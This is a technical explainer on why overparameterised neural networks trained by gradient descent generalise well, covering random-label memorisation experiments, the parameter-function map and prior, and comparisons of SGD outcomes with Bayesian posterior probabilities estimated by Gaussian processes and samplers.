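# Implicit bias toward low-error functions in overparameterised neural networks

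## What the bias is and why it is surprising

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In a classification task, the network takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "ship". Training adjusts the weights until the network's labels agree with the known labels of a set of examples, called the training set. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error on a small batch of examples, makes that change, and repeats the process with another batch, many thousands of times.

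The aim is for the network to label examples outside the training set correctly. Its generalisation error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source as the training data (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*). Nobody knows that source exactly, so researchers estimate the error as the fraction of examples the network gets wrong in a test set, which plays no part in training.

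A network is overparameterised when it has many more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. Such a network can reach zero training error with a vast number of different weight settings, called interpolators. Two interpolators may give different outputs on almost every input outside the training set. Nearly all interpolators do badly on new data, yet training tends to find one of the few that do well. This tendency is an implicit bias, meaning that training favours some equally good fits over others even though nobody programmed it to. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it as a way of breaking ties, and distinguish it from regularisation, in which the training method accepts a somewhat worse fit to the data to get a simpler solution.

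### Networks can memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the puzzle most clearly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. The labels then had no connection to the images, so there was no general pattern to learn. With the same networks, optimiser and settings, the networks still fitted the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Their accuracy on test images was about 10%, the same as random guessing.

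| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Alexnet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

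The same thing happened on ImageNet, a larger dataset with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A bigger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. A network could therefore fit the corrupted labels and still learn from the correct ones.

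A short proof in the same paper shows that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can memorise any n outputs for any n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, which turns them into n different numbers. It then uses n hidden ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, and places one threshold just below each number. The smallest input switches on only the first unit, the next switches on the first two, and so on. One can then solve for the output weights one at a time, since each new unit corrects the output for its own input without changing the outputs for smaller ones. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, with 2,352 pixel values each, the formula gives about 102,000 weights. The networks in the table have other shapes, but each has more than ten times that many weights.

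This is hard to reconcile with classical statistical learning theory, which explains learning in terms of capacity, roughly how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary data. If the capacity is small relative to the number of examples, then with high probability every function in the class has nearly the same error on new data as on the training set, so a low training error implies a low error on new data. One common measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is how well the class can match random plus-or-minus labels. A class that matches them perfectly has a complexity of about 1, the maximum, and the resulting bound on the error is trivial.

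Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random labels rule out one defence of the classical account, that the effective capacity is low because SGD only ever reaches a small part of the class. If the reachable part were small, training error and test error would have to stay close together. Random labels force the test error up, so the training error should have risen too, but it stayed near zero.

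Explicit regularisation does not explain why these networks generalise either. It helps, sometimes a good deal, but they keep most of their accuracy without it. On CIFAR-10, the Inception network scored 89.05% with random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and 85.75% without either. On ImageNet, removing regularisation reduced accuracy more, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but this was still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

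*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that this pattern is neither mysterious nor unique to neural networks, and reproduces it with a polynomial of very high order and a penalty that grows with the order of each term. When the data lie on a straight line, the fitted polynomial is that line, even though countless wigglier curves also pass through the points. When the data are pure noise, the polynomial wiggles as much as it needs to fit them. Wilson also points to older error bounds that cover such cases, which weight functions by a prior preference instead of penalising the size of the function class. This is a good argument against the idea that memorising noise and generalising well are incompatible, or that only neural networks do both. It doesn't explain where a network's preference comes from. The polynomial's preference comes from an explicit penalty,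 which the networks in the table did not have, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to favour compressible solutions more strongly.

The puzzle is also limited in scope because many large language models, as Wilson notes, are not overparameterised. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) ran a modern counterpart of the random-label test. They trained GPT-style models on random strings and found that the models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They mention a model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), or about 7 terabytes of text. Their own models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, but if the figure carries over, the 8-billion-parameter model could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Such a model cannot fit its data by memorising all of it, so the question of how training selects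 among perfect fits does not arise in the same form.

### Weights and functions

We can only say that training favours low-error functions if we can count functions, which is infeasible over all possible images. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) therefore counts them only on a fixed test set. In its experiments, a function is defined by the labels that a network fitting the training set gives to the test images. Two networks with different weights count as the same function if they label every test image the same way, even if they differ on other images.

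In their basic set-up, Mingard and colleagues train a network to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. The network has two hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 1.85 million parameters. They represent each function by its labels on the test images, a string of 100 zeros and ones. There are 2^100 such strings, about 1.3 × 10^30. One is correct on every image, and the great majority are wrong on roughly half. An overparameterised network may be able to express every string while still fitting the training set. Nobody can check 10^30 cases, but they found that their network could express functions across the full range of training and test errors. If training were equally likely to end at any string, the expected test error would be 50%, however many training images were used.

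Training searches over weights rather than strings. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function that the network then computes. *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) made this map central to the subject. Many settings give the same function. In a ReLU network without additive bias terms, for instance, doubling all the weights in one layer doubles the outputs and changes no label. This redundancy applies equally to every function, so it favours none of them. A bias arises if some functions take up a much larger share of the weight space than others.

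The prior P(f) measures that share. Draw all the weights at random from some fixed distribution, typically independent bell curves, and do no training. P(f) is the probability that the resulting network computes f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ

Here θ is a setting of the weights, M is the parameter-function map, and P_par is the distribution of the random weights. The bracket equals 1 when the network with weights θ computes f, and 0 otherwise.

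### From the prior to the posterior

Now bring in the training set S. Keep drawing random weights, throw away every draw that gets any training example wrong, and look at the functions that remain. The probability of finding f among them is the Bayesian posterior, P_B(f|S). (For this step f has to include the labels on the training inputs too, or one could not ask whether it fits.) Bayes' rule gives

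P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

The likelihood P(S|f) is 1 if f labels every training example correctly and 0 otherwise. The fit probability P(S), also called the marginal likelihood, is the chance that a function drawn at random from the prior fits the whole training set. It equals the sum of P(f) over all functions that fit. Since P(S) is the same for every function, the posterior probability of any function that fits is P(f) / P(S), which is proportional to its prior probability.

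Suppose, for illustration, that the test set has only two images, both truly of class 1. Four functions then fit the training data, and suppose their priors are unequal.

| Labels on the two test images | Test errors | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.00080 | 0.80 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.00015 | 0.15 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.00004 | 0.04 |
| 0, 0 | 2 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

The priors add up to 0.001, so one random draw in a thousand fits the training set. Dividing each prior by 0.001 gives its posterior, so the first function is still 80 times as probable as the last. The expected error is 10.5%, compared with 50% if the four functions had been equally likely.

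The same table also shows how such a bias can go wrong. If the true class of both images had been 0, with the priors unchanged, the expected error would have been 89.5%. A strongly unequal prior helps only if it favours the functions that real data follow. Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to compute functions with short descriptions, is relevant here.

### The architecture or the optimiser

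In practice, networks are trained with an optimiser such as SGD rather than by discarding random draws. The optimiser probability P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD, started from random weights, ends at f. For optimisers in general, it is written P_OPT(f|S). Mingard and colleagues normally stop each run after the first pass through the data that leaves no training errors. The probability then reflects how many starting points lead to f, weighted by how likely each one is.

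Bayes' rule does not constrain this quantity. In the made-up case, if SGD ended at the four functions with probabilities close to 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, the architecture would be enough to account for the result, since random draws would give nearly the same probabilities. If SGD instead reached the first function 99% of the time, the optimiser would be adding its own bias. If the four priors were equal and SGD still favoured the first function, the whole bias would come from the optimiser. Mingard and colleagues say they would not expect the two probabilities to match for an arbitrary learner, so they have to be compared by measurement.

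There is good reason to suspect that the bias comes from the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues show how this can happen in linear models, where the output is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. With at least as many weights as examples, the equations Xw = y (inputs times weights equals labels) typically have infinitely many solutions. Each SGD step adds a multiple of one training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero always remain a combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits all the labels, and it is also the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. SGD therefore selects the smallest-norm solution even though nothing in the training procedure explicitly requires a small norm. It is unclear how much this explains, because when the same researchers preprocessed MNIST with a wavelet transform, the norm of this solution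 rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error fell by half.

One can isolate the architecture's effect by removing the optimiser. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study what they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule, which picks weights uniformly at random from all the interpolators within a fixed range, so any success it has cannot be due to the optimiser. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compare randomly sampled networks that fit the training data with SGD-trained ones as width or depth increases. They attribute an effect to the architecture if both kinds of network respond alike to the change, and to the optimiser if they respond differently.

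"Architecture" in these comparisons is shorthand for both the wiring and the distribution of the random weights, because P(f) depends on both. The meaning of "implicit bias" also varies between papers. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) uses the term only for the learning algorithm's contribution, which it contrasts with "model-based properties".

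### Two questions about generalisation

Much of the disagreement over SGD comes from conflating two questions that Mingard and colleagues separate. The first is why overparameterised networks generalise at all. The second is how a better architecture or better training settings can make them generalise more. In the CIFAR-10 results above, the first question concerns why a plain fully connected network scores about 50% when guessing scores 10%. The second concerns the improvement from 50% to 86% with the Inception network, and to 89% with regularisers on.

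Much of the research on SGD is about the second question. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite studies in which replacing SGD with plain gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, changed generalisation by at most a few per cent. That difference can matter a lot in engineering, but it is far too small to account for the first gap. The comparison does not rule out gradient descent itself as the cause, because both methods follow the gradient and a bias they share would not show up.

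The most direct evidence on the first question comes from training one network many thousands of times and recording which function each run finds. Researchers have also estimated the probability of functions at every level of error and examined what untrained networks compute. Others use guess and check, drawing random weights until they fit the training data, or estimate volumes in weight space. Both approaches provide evidence about the volume hypothesis, the claim that interpolators which generalise well fill most of the space that interpolators occupy. The remaining evidence is mathematical. Some proofs give conditions under which a random interpolator generalises, and work on simpler models, such as *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026), calculates how a typical interpolator performs and compares it with those that training algorithms find.

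## Training the same network many times and recording which function it learns

Mingard and colleagues trained several kinds of network many times, starting each run from new random weights, and recorded which function each run learned. They then estimated the Bayesian posterior probabilities of the same functions with a separate calculation that involves no training, to compare them with how often training produced each function.

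### Counting trained networks

The training set S and the test set stay fixed throughout. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw all the weights at random from a truncated bell curve. In a fully connected layer of width w, its standard deviation is 1/√w.
2. Train until the first epoch (one pass through the training data) with no training errors. Discard any run that doesn't get there within a set limit.
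3. Run the trained network on the test inputs and record its function, writing 1 for each positive output and 0 for each of the others.
4. Repeat n times. The estimate of P_OPT(f|S) is the number of runs that ended at f, divided by n.

Mingard and colleagues typically used between 10^4 and 10^6 training runs. All their tasks have two classes, so one bit per test input is enough to record which function the network learned.

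The experiments used two loss functions, the quantities that the optimiser minimises. Squared loss is the squared distance between the network's output and a target of +1 or −1. Cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The choice matters here mainly because it determines how accurately one can estimate the posterior.

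### Estimating the posterior without training

Almost no random draw of the weights would fit 10,000 training images, so Mingard and colleagues could not estimate P_B(f|S) by sampling weights at random and discarding those that didn't fit. They approximated it with a neural network Gaussian process instead.

This approximation relies on the network being very wide. Each unit in an untrained network adds up signals from the layer below, each multiplied by an independent random weight. When that layer is very wide, the sum follows a bell curve. In the limit of infinite width, the network's outputs on any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, so its outputs on 10,000 training images and 100 test images are a single draw from a 10,100-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The mean is zero, and the covariance matrix K records how strongly the outputs on each pair of images vary together. K depends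 on the architecture and the spread of the random weights, and one can calculate it without building a network.

For squared loss, conditioning on the training labels is then a matter of linear algebra. Write K_SS for the part of K that relates training images to each other, K_TS for the part that relates test images to training images, K_ST for its transpose, and K_TT for the part that relates test images to each other. If y is the list of training targets, the outputs on the test images follow a Gaussian distribution with

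mean = K_TS (K_SS + σ²I)⁻¹ y

covariance = K_TT − K_TS (K_SS + σ²I)⁻¹ K_ST

Here I is the identity matrix, and σ², set to 0.002, allows outputs to miss their targets slightly. Mingard and colleagues drew from this distribution many times, in some cases a million or more, turned each draw into a string of zeros and ones, and counted the strings as they had for the trained networks. The formula is exact, but its condition differs slightly from that of guess and check, because it requires training outputs close to +1 or −1 rather than just the correct labels.

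For cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues required only that the labels be correct, and there is no exact formula for the probability of that. They used expectation propagation, a standard method that replaces an intractable distribution with a similar Gaussian one, to estimate the probability that a random network gives any specified labels to any specified inputs. They applied it once to the training and test inputs together, for P(f), and once to the training inputs alone, for P(S), and divided the first by the second. This method can estimate the probability of functions too rare to appear in any sample, but it is less accurate and tends to give values that are too low. In most experiments they therefore multiplied the results by a constant, chosen so that the probabilities of the functions they had found added up to 1. The constant was 3.59 for their main network, but about 115,000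 for a network that classified film reviews. Because of this scaling, the cross-entropy comparisons test only relative probabilities, while the squared-loss comparisons also test absolute ones.

### The main experiment

The main experiment used the network and the odd-or-even digit task described earlier. With squared loss, Mingard and colleagues trained the network a million times with SGD and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process.

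Out of about 10^30 possible functions, 913 appeared in both samples. They accounted for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Gaussian process. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both cases. For these common functions, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, whereas the average probability over all functions that fit the training data is about 10^-30. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process, so SGD did slightly worse than random sampling would have done.

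The agreement between SGD and random sampling across 913 functions is evidence that both are biased toward similar functions, but it amounts to far fewer than 913 separate confirmations. Mingard and colleagues found that a few test images were much harder than the rest, and that errors on different images were close to independent. If a network gets one image wrong half the time and another a tenth of the time, it gets both wrong in about one run in twenty. Ten doubtful images are enough to produce 1,024 different strings of predictions, so much of the agreement over hundreds of functions is agreement about which few images are hard, and how hard they are.

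A third method suggests that an error below 2% doesn't guarantee this much overlap between two learners. The neural tangent kernel approximates gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Its mean error was 1.69%, between those of the other two methods. Yet the functions it found in ten million samples accounted for only 65.8% of the probability under SGD and 77.5% under the Gaussian process. It put much of its own probability on a single function with two errors. Oddly, this idealised version of gradient descent matched SGD less well than the Gaussian process did, though the Gaussian process involves no training. Mingard and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suggested that the infinitely small steps might be responsible.

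### Other networks, data and training-set sizes

The agreement also holds for other kinds of network, though often less closely. The table gives results from the squared-loss experiments, in which both probabilities come from sampling. Adam, Adagrad and Adadelta are variants of SGD that adjust the step size separately for each weight. The last two columns give the share of each method's probability that falls on functions both methods found.

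| Network and data | Optimiser | Error, trained | Error, Gaussian process | Shared functions, trained | Shared functions, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Fully connected, MNIST, 1,000 training images | Adagrad | 2.68% | 5.29% | about 40% | not given |
| Convolutional with max-pooling, Fashion-MNIST | SGD | 2.01% | 2.00% | not given | not given |
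| LSTM, IMDb film reviews | Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Fully connected, ionosphere radar data | Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |

Mingard and colleagues split Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, into two groups and used a convolutional network with max-pooling to classify them. A convolutional network detects the same small patterns all over an image, and max-pooling keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. SGD and the Gaussian process both produced one particular function more than 99% of the time. This is a close match, but it is little evidence of how the two rank other functions.

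The LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, judged whether film reviews were positive. It trained so slowly that the squared-loss comparison had only 2,200 runs, against 26,000 samples from the Gaussian process, and the small samples may explain some of the missing overlap. With the ionosphere data, a small set of radar measurements with 301 training examples, nearly everything Adam found also appeared in the Gaussian process sample. But more than half of the posterior probability lay on functions that Adam never found, so Adam was the more selective of the two, at least at this level of sampling.

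The result for 1,000 training images is the strongest evidence against the idea that the optimiser hardly matters. Adagrad's error was about half that of the Gaussian process, and most of its runs ended at functions that the Gaussian process sample didn't contain. The gap narrowed with more data. With 5,000 images, the error was 1.24% for Adagrad and 1.98% for the Gaussian process, and with 10,000 it was 1.14% and 1.61%. Mingard and colleagues attribute the closer agreement to the posterior, which concentrates more sharply on low-error functions as the training set grows. Even in the worst case, though, random sampling got 5.29% of the images wrong, compared with 50% for guessing, so the architecture still accounts for most of the improvement over chance.

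When Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling to a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST with Adam and cross-entropy loss, the error fell from 2.25% to 1.96%. The most probable function, which has one error, became more probable both under Adam and in the posterior. One would expect this if pooling improves generalisation by changing the parameter-function map.

### What the optimiser changes

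The posterior is the same whichever optimiser one uses, so any difference between optimisers must come from training. Mingard and colleagues call these differences second-order effects, because they are small next to the enormous range of function probabilities. They are not small in terms of the error rate. On the odd-or-even task with cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 images, four variants of SGD gave these mean errors:

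| Optimiser | Mean test error |
|---|---|
| RMSprop | 1.02% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% |
| Adam | 2.20% |
| Adagrad | 2.63% |

Training with RMSprop or Adadelta was more likely to produce the functions with the fewest errors. This doesn't support a general ranking of the optimisers, since all the errors come from the same 100 images. On a second set of 100 images, Adam's error was 1.62%, compared with 2.20% on the first.

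Batch size had about as large an effect. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the mean error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images, 2.20% for batches of 128 and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate, which scales each step, lowered the error for batches of 512 to 2.14% and gave the most common functions nearly the same probabilities as with batches of 128. With squared loss, the larger batches instead gave lower error, 1.22% for batches of 128 compared with 1.88% for batches of 32. This reversal counts against any simple rule that noisier training generalises better. Across a broader range of settings, with learning rates from 0.01 to 8 times the default, P_OPT still rose and fell with P_B.

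These effects bear on how to make a network that already generalises generalise better. All four optimisers in the table are more than 47 percentage points better than guessing, while the best and worst differ by 1.6 points.

### Why the two probabilities might agree

It is not obvious why gradient descent should find each function about as often as drawing weights at random does. Mingard and colleagues offer an argument about volumes, which they describe as heuristic.

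The posterior probability of a function reflects how much weight space the function fills. The optimiser probability reflects the size of the function's basin of attraction, which is roughly the set of starting points from which training leads to it. If one function fills 10^20 times as much weight space as another, SGD can reach both equally often only if the smaller region has a basin vastly larger than itself. This is possible, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if it happened for many functions. Mingard and colleagues therefore expect the two volumes to be correlated when the amount of weight space that functions fill varies over many orders of magnitude.

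If this argument is right, the agreement should weaken when the posterior is more even, and it did weaken when they randomised some of the training labels. The argument explains why SGD avoids extremely improbable functions better than it explains the close match among the common ones. The probabilities of the functions seen in a million runs span only about six orders of magnitude, and the argument doesn't imply that each function's probability under SGD should be within a factor of ten of its posterior probability.

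A second argument comes from statistical physics. If one adds equal random noise in every direction to gradient descent and trains for long enough, the weights settle into a distribution with the form of a Bayesian posterior. However, the noise in SGD is stronger in some directions than in others, and settling may take impossibly long. Most of the runs in these experiments also stop at the first perfect fit. Mingard and colleagues prefer an analogy with evolution that doesn't require the weights to settle, in which mutation tends to find first the RNA shapes that the most genetic sequences produce. In some of their results with cross-entropy loss, training for another 64 epochs after the first perfect fit brought the probabilities closer to the posterior, which suggests that training time also matters.

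In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) call the claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior "likely false for real-world neural networks". Besides the waiting time, they point out that SGD doesn't cover a low-loss region evenly when the region's walls are steeper in some directions than in others. They endorse a weaker claim, that the chance of ending up in a region is proportional to the region's share of the prior. The experiments of Mingard and colleagues come closer to testing this weaker claim, since counting labels ignores where within a region each run stops.

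Scherlis and Belrose also suggest that optimisers such as Adam and Adagrad should generalise worse than SGD, because they partly undo the advantage that simple functions get from their larger volume. The MNIST results do not support this. With squared loss and 64 extra epochs, Adagrad had an error of 1.53%, compared with 1.88% for SGD without the extra epochs.

### Limits of the design

The test set has to be small because the number of runs needed grows rapidly with its size. Suppose that the most common string of labels on 100 images has a probability of 0.1. With another 100 images of similar difficulty and nearly independent errors, the most common string on all 200 would have a probability of about 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Doubling the test set roughly squares every probability and therefore the number of runs needed, so a million runs would become a trillion. The drawback of a small test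 set is that each "function" lumps together many that would differ on other images.

A million runs also cannot reliably detect functions with probabilities much below one in a million. This hardly affects the mean error, since the functions that both methods found account for nearly all of the runs. But it means the runs cannot test the larger claim that high-error functions are as improbable under SGD as under the posterior. Mingard and colleagues could estimate the posterior probabilities of such functions by expectation propagation but could not measure how often SGD reaches them, and they describe the claim as a conjecture.

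The tasks were also easy. Each had only two classes, and most of the trained networks misclassified fewer than 6% of the test inputs. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may have a larger influence where errors are more frequent. *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, a plain-language account of the work, adds that they had not extensively tested some other settings, including the "chaotic regime" of networks with tanh units. This regime arises when the random weights are large, and in it the preference for simple functions fades with depth.

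The most serious objection is that the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, whereas the trained networks had layers of at most 1,024 units. *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that gradient descent does not carry out exact Bayesian inference at finite width. At infinite width, a modified form of gradient descent that trains only the last layer can do so. The results for SGD and the Gaussian process nearly match, but they come from finite and infinite networks respectively, so a difference due to width could hide or imitate a difference due to the optimiser.

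### Checking the posterior at finite width

For a very small network, one can sample the posterior directly instead of approximating it. Mingard and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. They trained it on 32 of the 128 possible input combinations. They also drew random weights 10^10 times and kept the draws that fitted the training set. The frequencies of the resulting functions correlated with their frequencies under SGD and were similar in size. With cross-entropy loss, SGD favoured the most probable functions about twice as strongly as random sampling did.

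The same test showed that expectation propagation can be unreliable. Its probabilities were about right for the simplest target functions but far too low for more complex ones. For the most complex targets, samples from its approximate posterior never contained the same function twice. The Gaussian process with squared loss did much better, so the squared-loss experiments are more trustworthy. However, the test covered only fairly simple targets, because random draws had to be able to fit them.

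Larger networks need a cleverer way of sampling. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a method that resembles SGD with carefully measured noise. They applied it to ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, and to a text network on film reviews. Their samples come from a distribution proportional to

exp(−U(θ)/T)

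where U(θ) is the total training loss plus a term for how improbable the weights θ are under the prior. The temperature T equals 1 for the true posterior, and lower temperatures concentrate the samples on weights with a low U.

At T = 1, the averaged predictions of the sampled networks were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. They improved markedly once T fell below about 0.1. Wenzel and colleagues named this improvement the cold posterior effect. Taken at face value, it suggests that SGD contributes something the posterior lacks.

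They tested several possible causes of SGD's advantage over the sampler. Their sampler agreed with a more exact one on small networks, and changing the batch size made little difference. To check whether SGD benefits from its starting point, they trained a network with SGD, let the sampler change its weights for 500 epochs, and then switched back to SGD, which returned to its former accuracy. The advantage therefore didn't depend on staying near a favourable start. The prior seemed a more likely cause, since random networks drawn from it tended to put nearly all images into the same few classes, but changing the spread of the weights didn't remove the effect.

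Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reached a different conclusion using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is more accurate but needs far more computation. The method treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides over a landscape and occasionally gets a random push. It follows the gradient to propose each move, then accepts or rejects the proposal so that, in the long run, the samples follow the posterior. On CIFAR-10, they obtained 720 samples using 512 specialised processors and as much computation as 60 million epochs of SGD.

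At T = 1 the posterior now did better than SGD. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which is training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images. When they turned off augmentation in the code Wenzel and colleagues had used, the effect disappeared.

Later work complicates this explanation. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of the three factors in its title alone, where curation means carefully selecting training examples. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the effect implies underfitting, meaning that the posterior at T = 1 fits the data less well than it could. This makes the effect less of a concern for the results on MNIST, because P_B(f|S) as defined earlier allows only weights that classify every training image correctly,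 whereas the posterior at T = 1 also gives some probability to weights that misclassify some images. Mingard and colleagues describe the requirement that every image be classified correctly as a "low temperature" version of cross-entropy loss.

Izmailov and colleagues also measured how often other methods choose the same class as the posterior. Their figures are for averaged predictions, so the fair comparison is between the average over posterior samples and the average over 50 networks trained with SGD from different starts. The corrupted images in the table are CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

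| | Accuracy | Agreement with posterior | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior samples, averaged | 89.64% | 94.01% | 70.91% | 86.00% |
| 50 SGD networks, averaged | 88.49% | 91.52% | 76.99% | 79.29% |
| One SGD network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 71.04% | 72.01% |

The agreement figures in the first row compare one run of the sampler with two others, so they measure the agreement to expect from the method itself. On ordinary test images, the averaged SGD networks come within 2.5 percentage points of that figure, and their accuracy is about one point lower than the posterior's. A finite network can therefore generalise well on CIFAR-10 without SGD, which is the main claim that the width objection had put in doubt.

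On the corrupted images, the averaged SGD networks are six points more accurate than the posterior, and their agreement with the posterior is nearly seven points lower than the sampler's agreement with itself. SGD and the posterior evidently favour functions that behave similarly on familiar images but less so on others. An experiment that identifies functions by their outputs on 100 ordinary test images would miss this difference. The sampler is also a somewhat doubtful reference for the posterior. Separate runs gave similar predictions, but some individual weights differed so much between runs that the sampler can't have explored the whole posterior.

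Researchers are still testing how accurate infinite-width approximations are. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares posterior samples from finite networks on CIFAR-10 with the infinite-width prediction and with a theory that corrects for limited width. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) uses a theory of rare outcomes to make a similar comparison for a network of width 128 that learns a step function. These comparisons cover only the posterior, so they do not show how often SGD reaches each function.

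*Almost Bayesian* (2025) compares SGD with the posterior at finite width, on a much smaller problem. It trains many identical networks with SGD to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points, groups the solutions into clusters, and compares each cluster's share of SGD runs with its share of posterior samples. SGD favoured one cluster. Its distribution matched the posterior almost entirely, but only after a correction that rescales the SGD probabilities by an adjustable exponent, here 0.5. Because the exponent came from comparing the theory with the SGD results themselves, and the posterior samples were approximate, this is weaker evidence for agreement than the direct count on the seven-input network, which needed no adjustment.

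## Counting functions at each level of error

A million training runs find only the functions that training produces fairly often, nearly all of which make few test errors. Mingard and colleagues therefore chose functions by their error rate, from 0% to 100%, whether or not any run had found them, and estimated the posterior probability P_B(f|S) of each. The estimates also show how strong the bias toward low error has to be, because functions with many errors vastly outnumber functions with few.

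### How many functions make k errors

Write |E| for the number of test inputs. When there are only two classes, a function's errors determine its labels, so the number of functions with exactly k errors is the number of ways to choose k inputs from |E|:

C(|E|, k) = |E|! / (k! (|E| − k)!)

With 100 test images, one function makes no errors, 100 functions make one, 4,950 make two and 161,700 make three. The count peaks at 1.0 × 10^29 at 50 errors. Slightly more than half of all 2^100 functions make between 47 and 53 errors. Only 166,751 make three or fewer, which is about 1.3 × 10^-25 of the total.

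The probability that a random draw from the posterior makes exactly k errors is this count multiplied by an average:

P(k errors) = C(|E|, k) × (mean of P_B(f|S) over all functions with k errors)

Mingard and colleagues call the count an "entropic" factor, by analogy with entropy in physics, which reflects the number of ways to arrange a system. A network generalises well only if the mean probability falls faster than the count rises as errors increase. The count grows by a factor of about 6 × 10^23 between 3 errors and 50. Even if the average 50-error function were 10^20 times less probable than the average 3-error function, a random draw would still be thousands of times more likely to make 50 errors than 3.

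### Estimating the probability at each level

Nobody can calculate the probabilities of 10^29 functions, so Mingard and colleagues estimated each mean from a small random sample:

1. Start with the correct labels for the test images, choose k of them at random, and flip those labels.
2. Use expectation propagation, as in the cross-entropy experiments, to estimate P_B(f|S) for the resulting function.
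3. Do this for 10 to 20 functions at each error level and average the results.

For the network that classifies digits as odd or even, the mean logarithm of P_B(f|S) fell almost linearly as the number of errors rose. Each additional error therefore divides the probability of a typical function by roughly the same factor. This decrease was steep enough to outweigh the growing number of functions at higher error levels, so the estimated total probability was highest at low error levels. The trained networks also made few errors.

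Mingard and colleagues found the same strong bias in a fully connected and a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, and in the LSTM on film reviews. The fall also became steeper with more training data.

Because the posterior is proportional to the prior, the straight line also describes untrained networks. A random network that happens to label all 10,000 training digits correctly will very rarely get half of the test digits wrong, because it would have to treat them differently from thousands of similar training digits.

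### A worked example

A simple model shows how the count and the bias combine. Suppose that every extra error divides a function's probability by the same number r, whichever image the error is on. If the zero-error function has probability P₀, each function with k errors has probability P₀ / r^k. The probabilities of all the functions have to add up to 1, which gives

P₀ = (r / (1 + r))^100

The number of errors then follows a binomial distribution, as if the network got each image wrong independently with probability 1/(1 + r). The mean number of errors in 100 images is 100/(1 + r), so a mean of 2 errors requires r = 49.

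| Errors | Number of functions | Probability of each | Probability of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0027 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 5.5 × 10^-5 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 1.1 × 10^-6 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 2.3 × 10^-8 | 0.09 |
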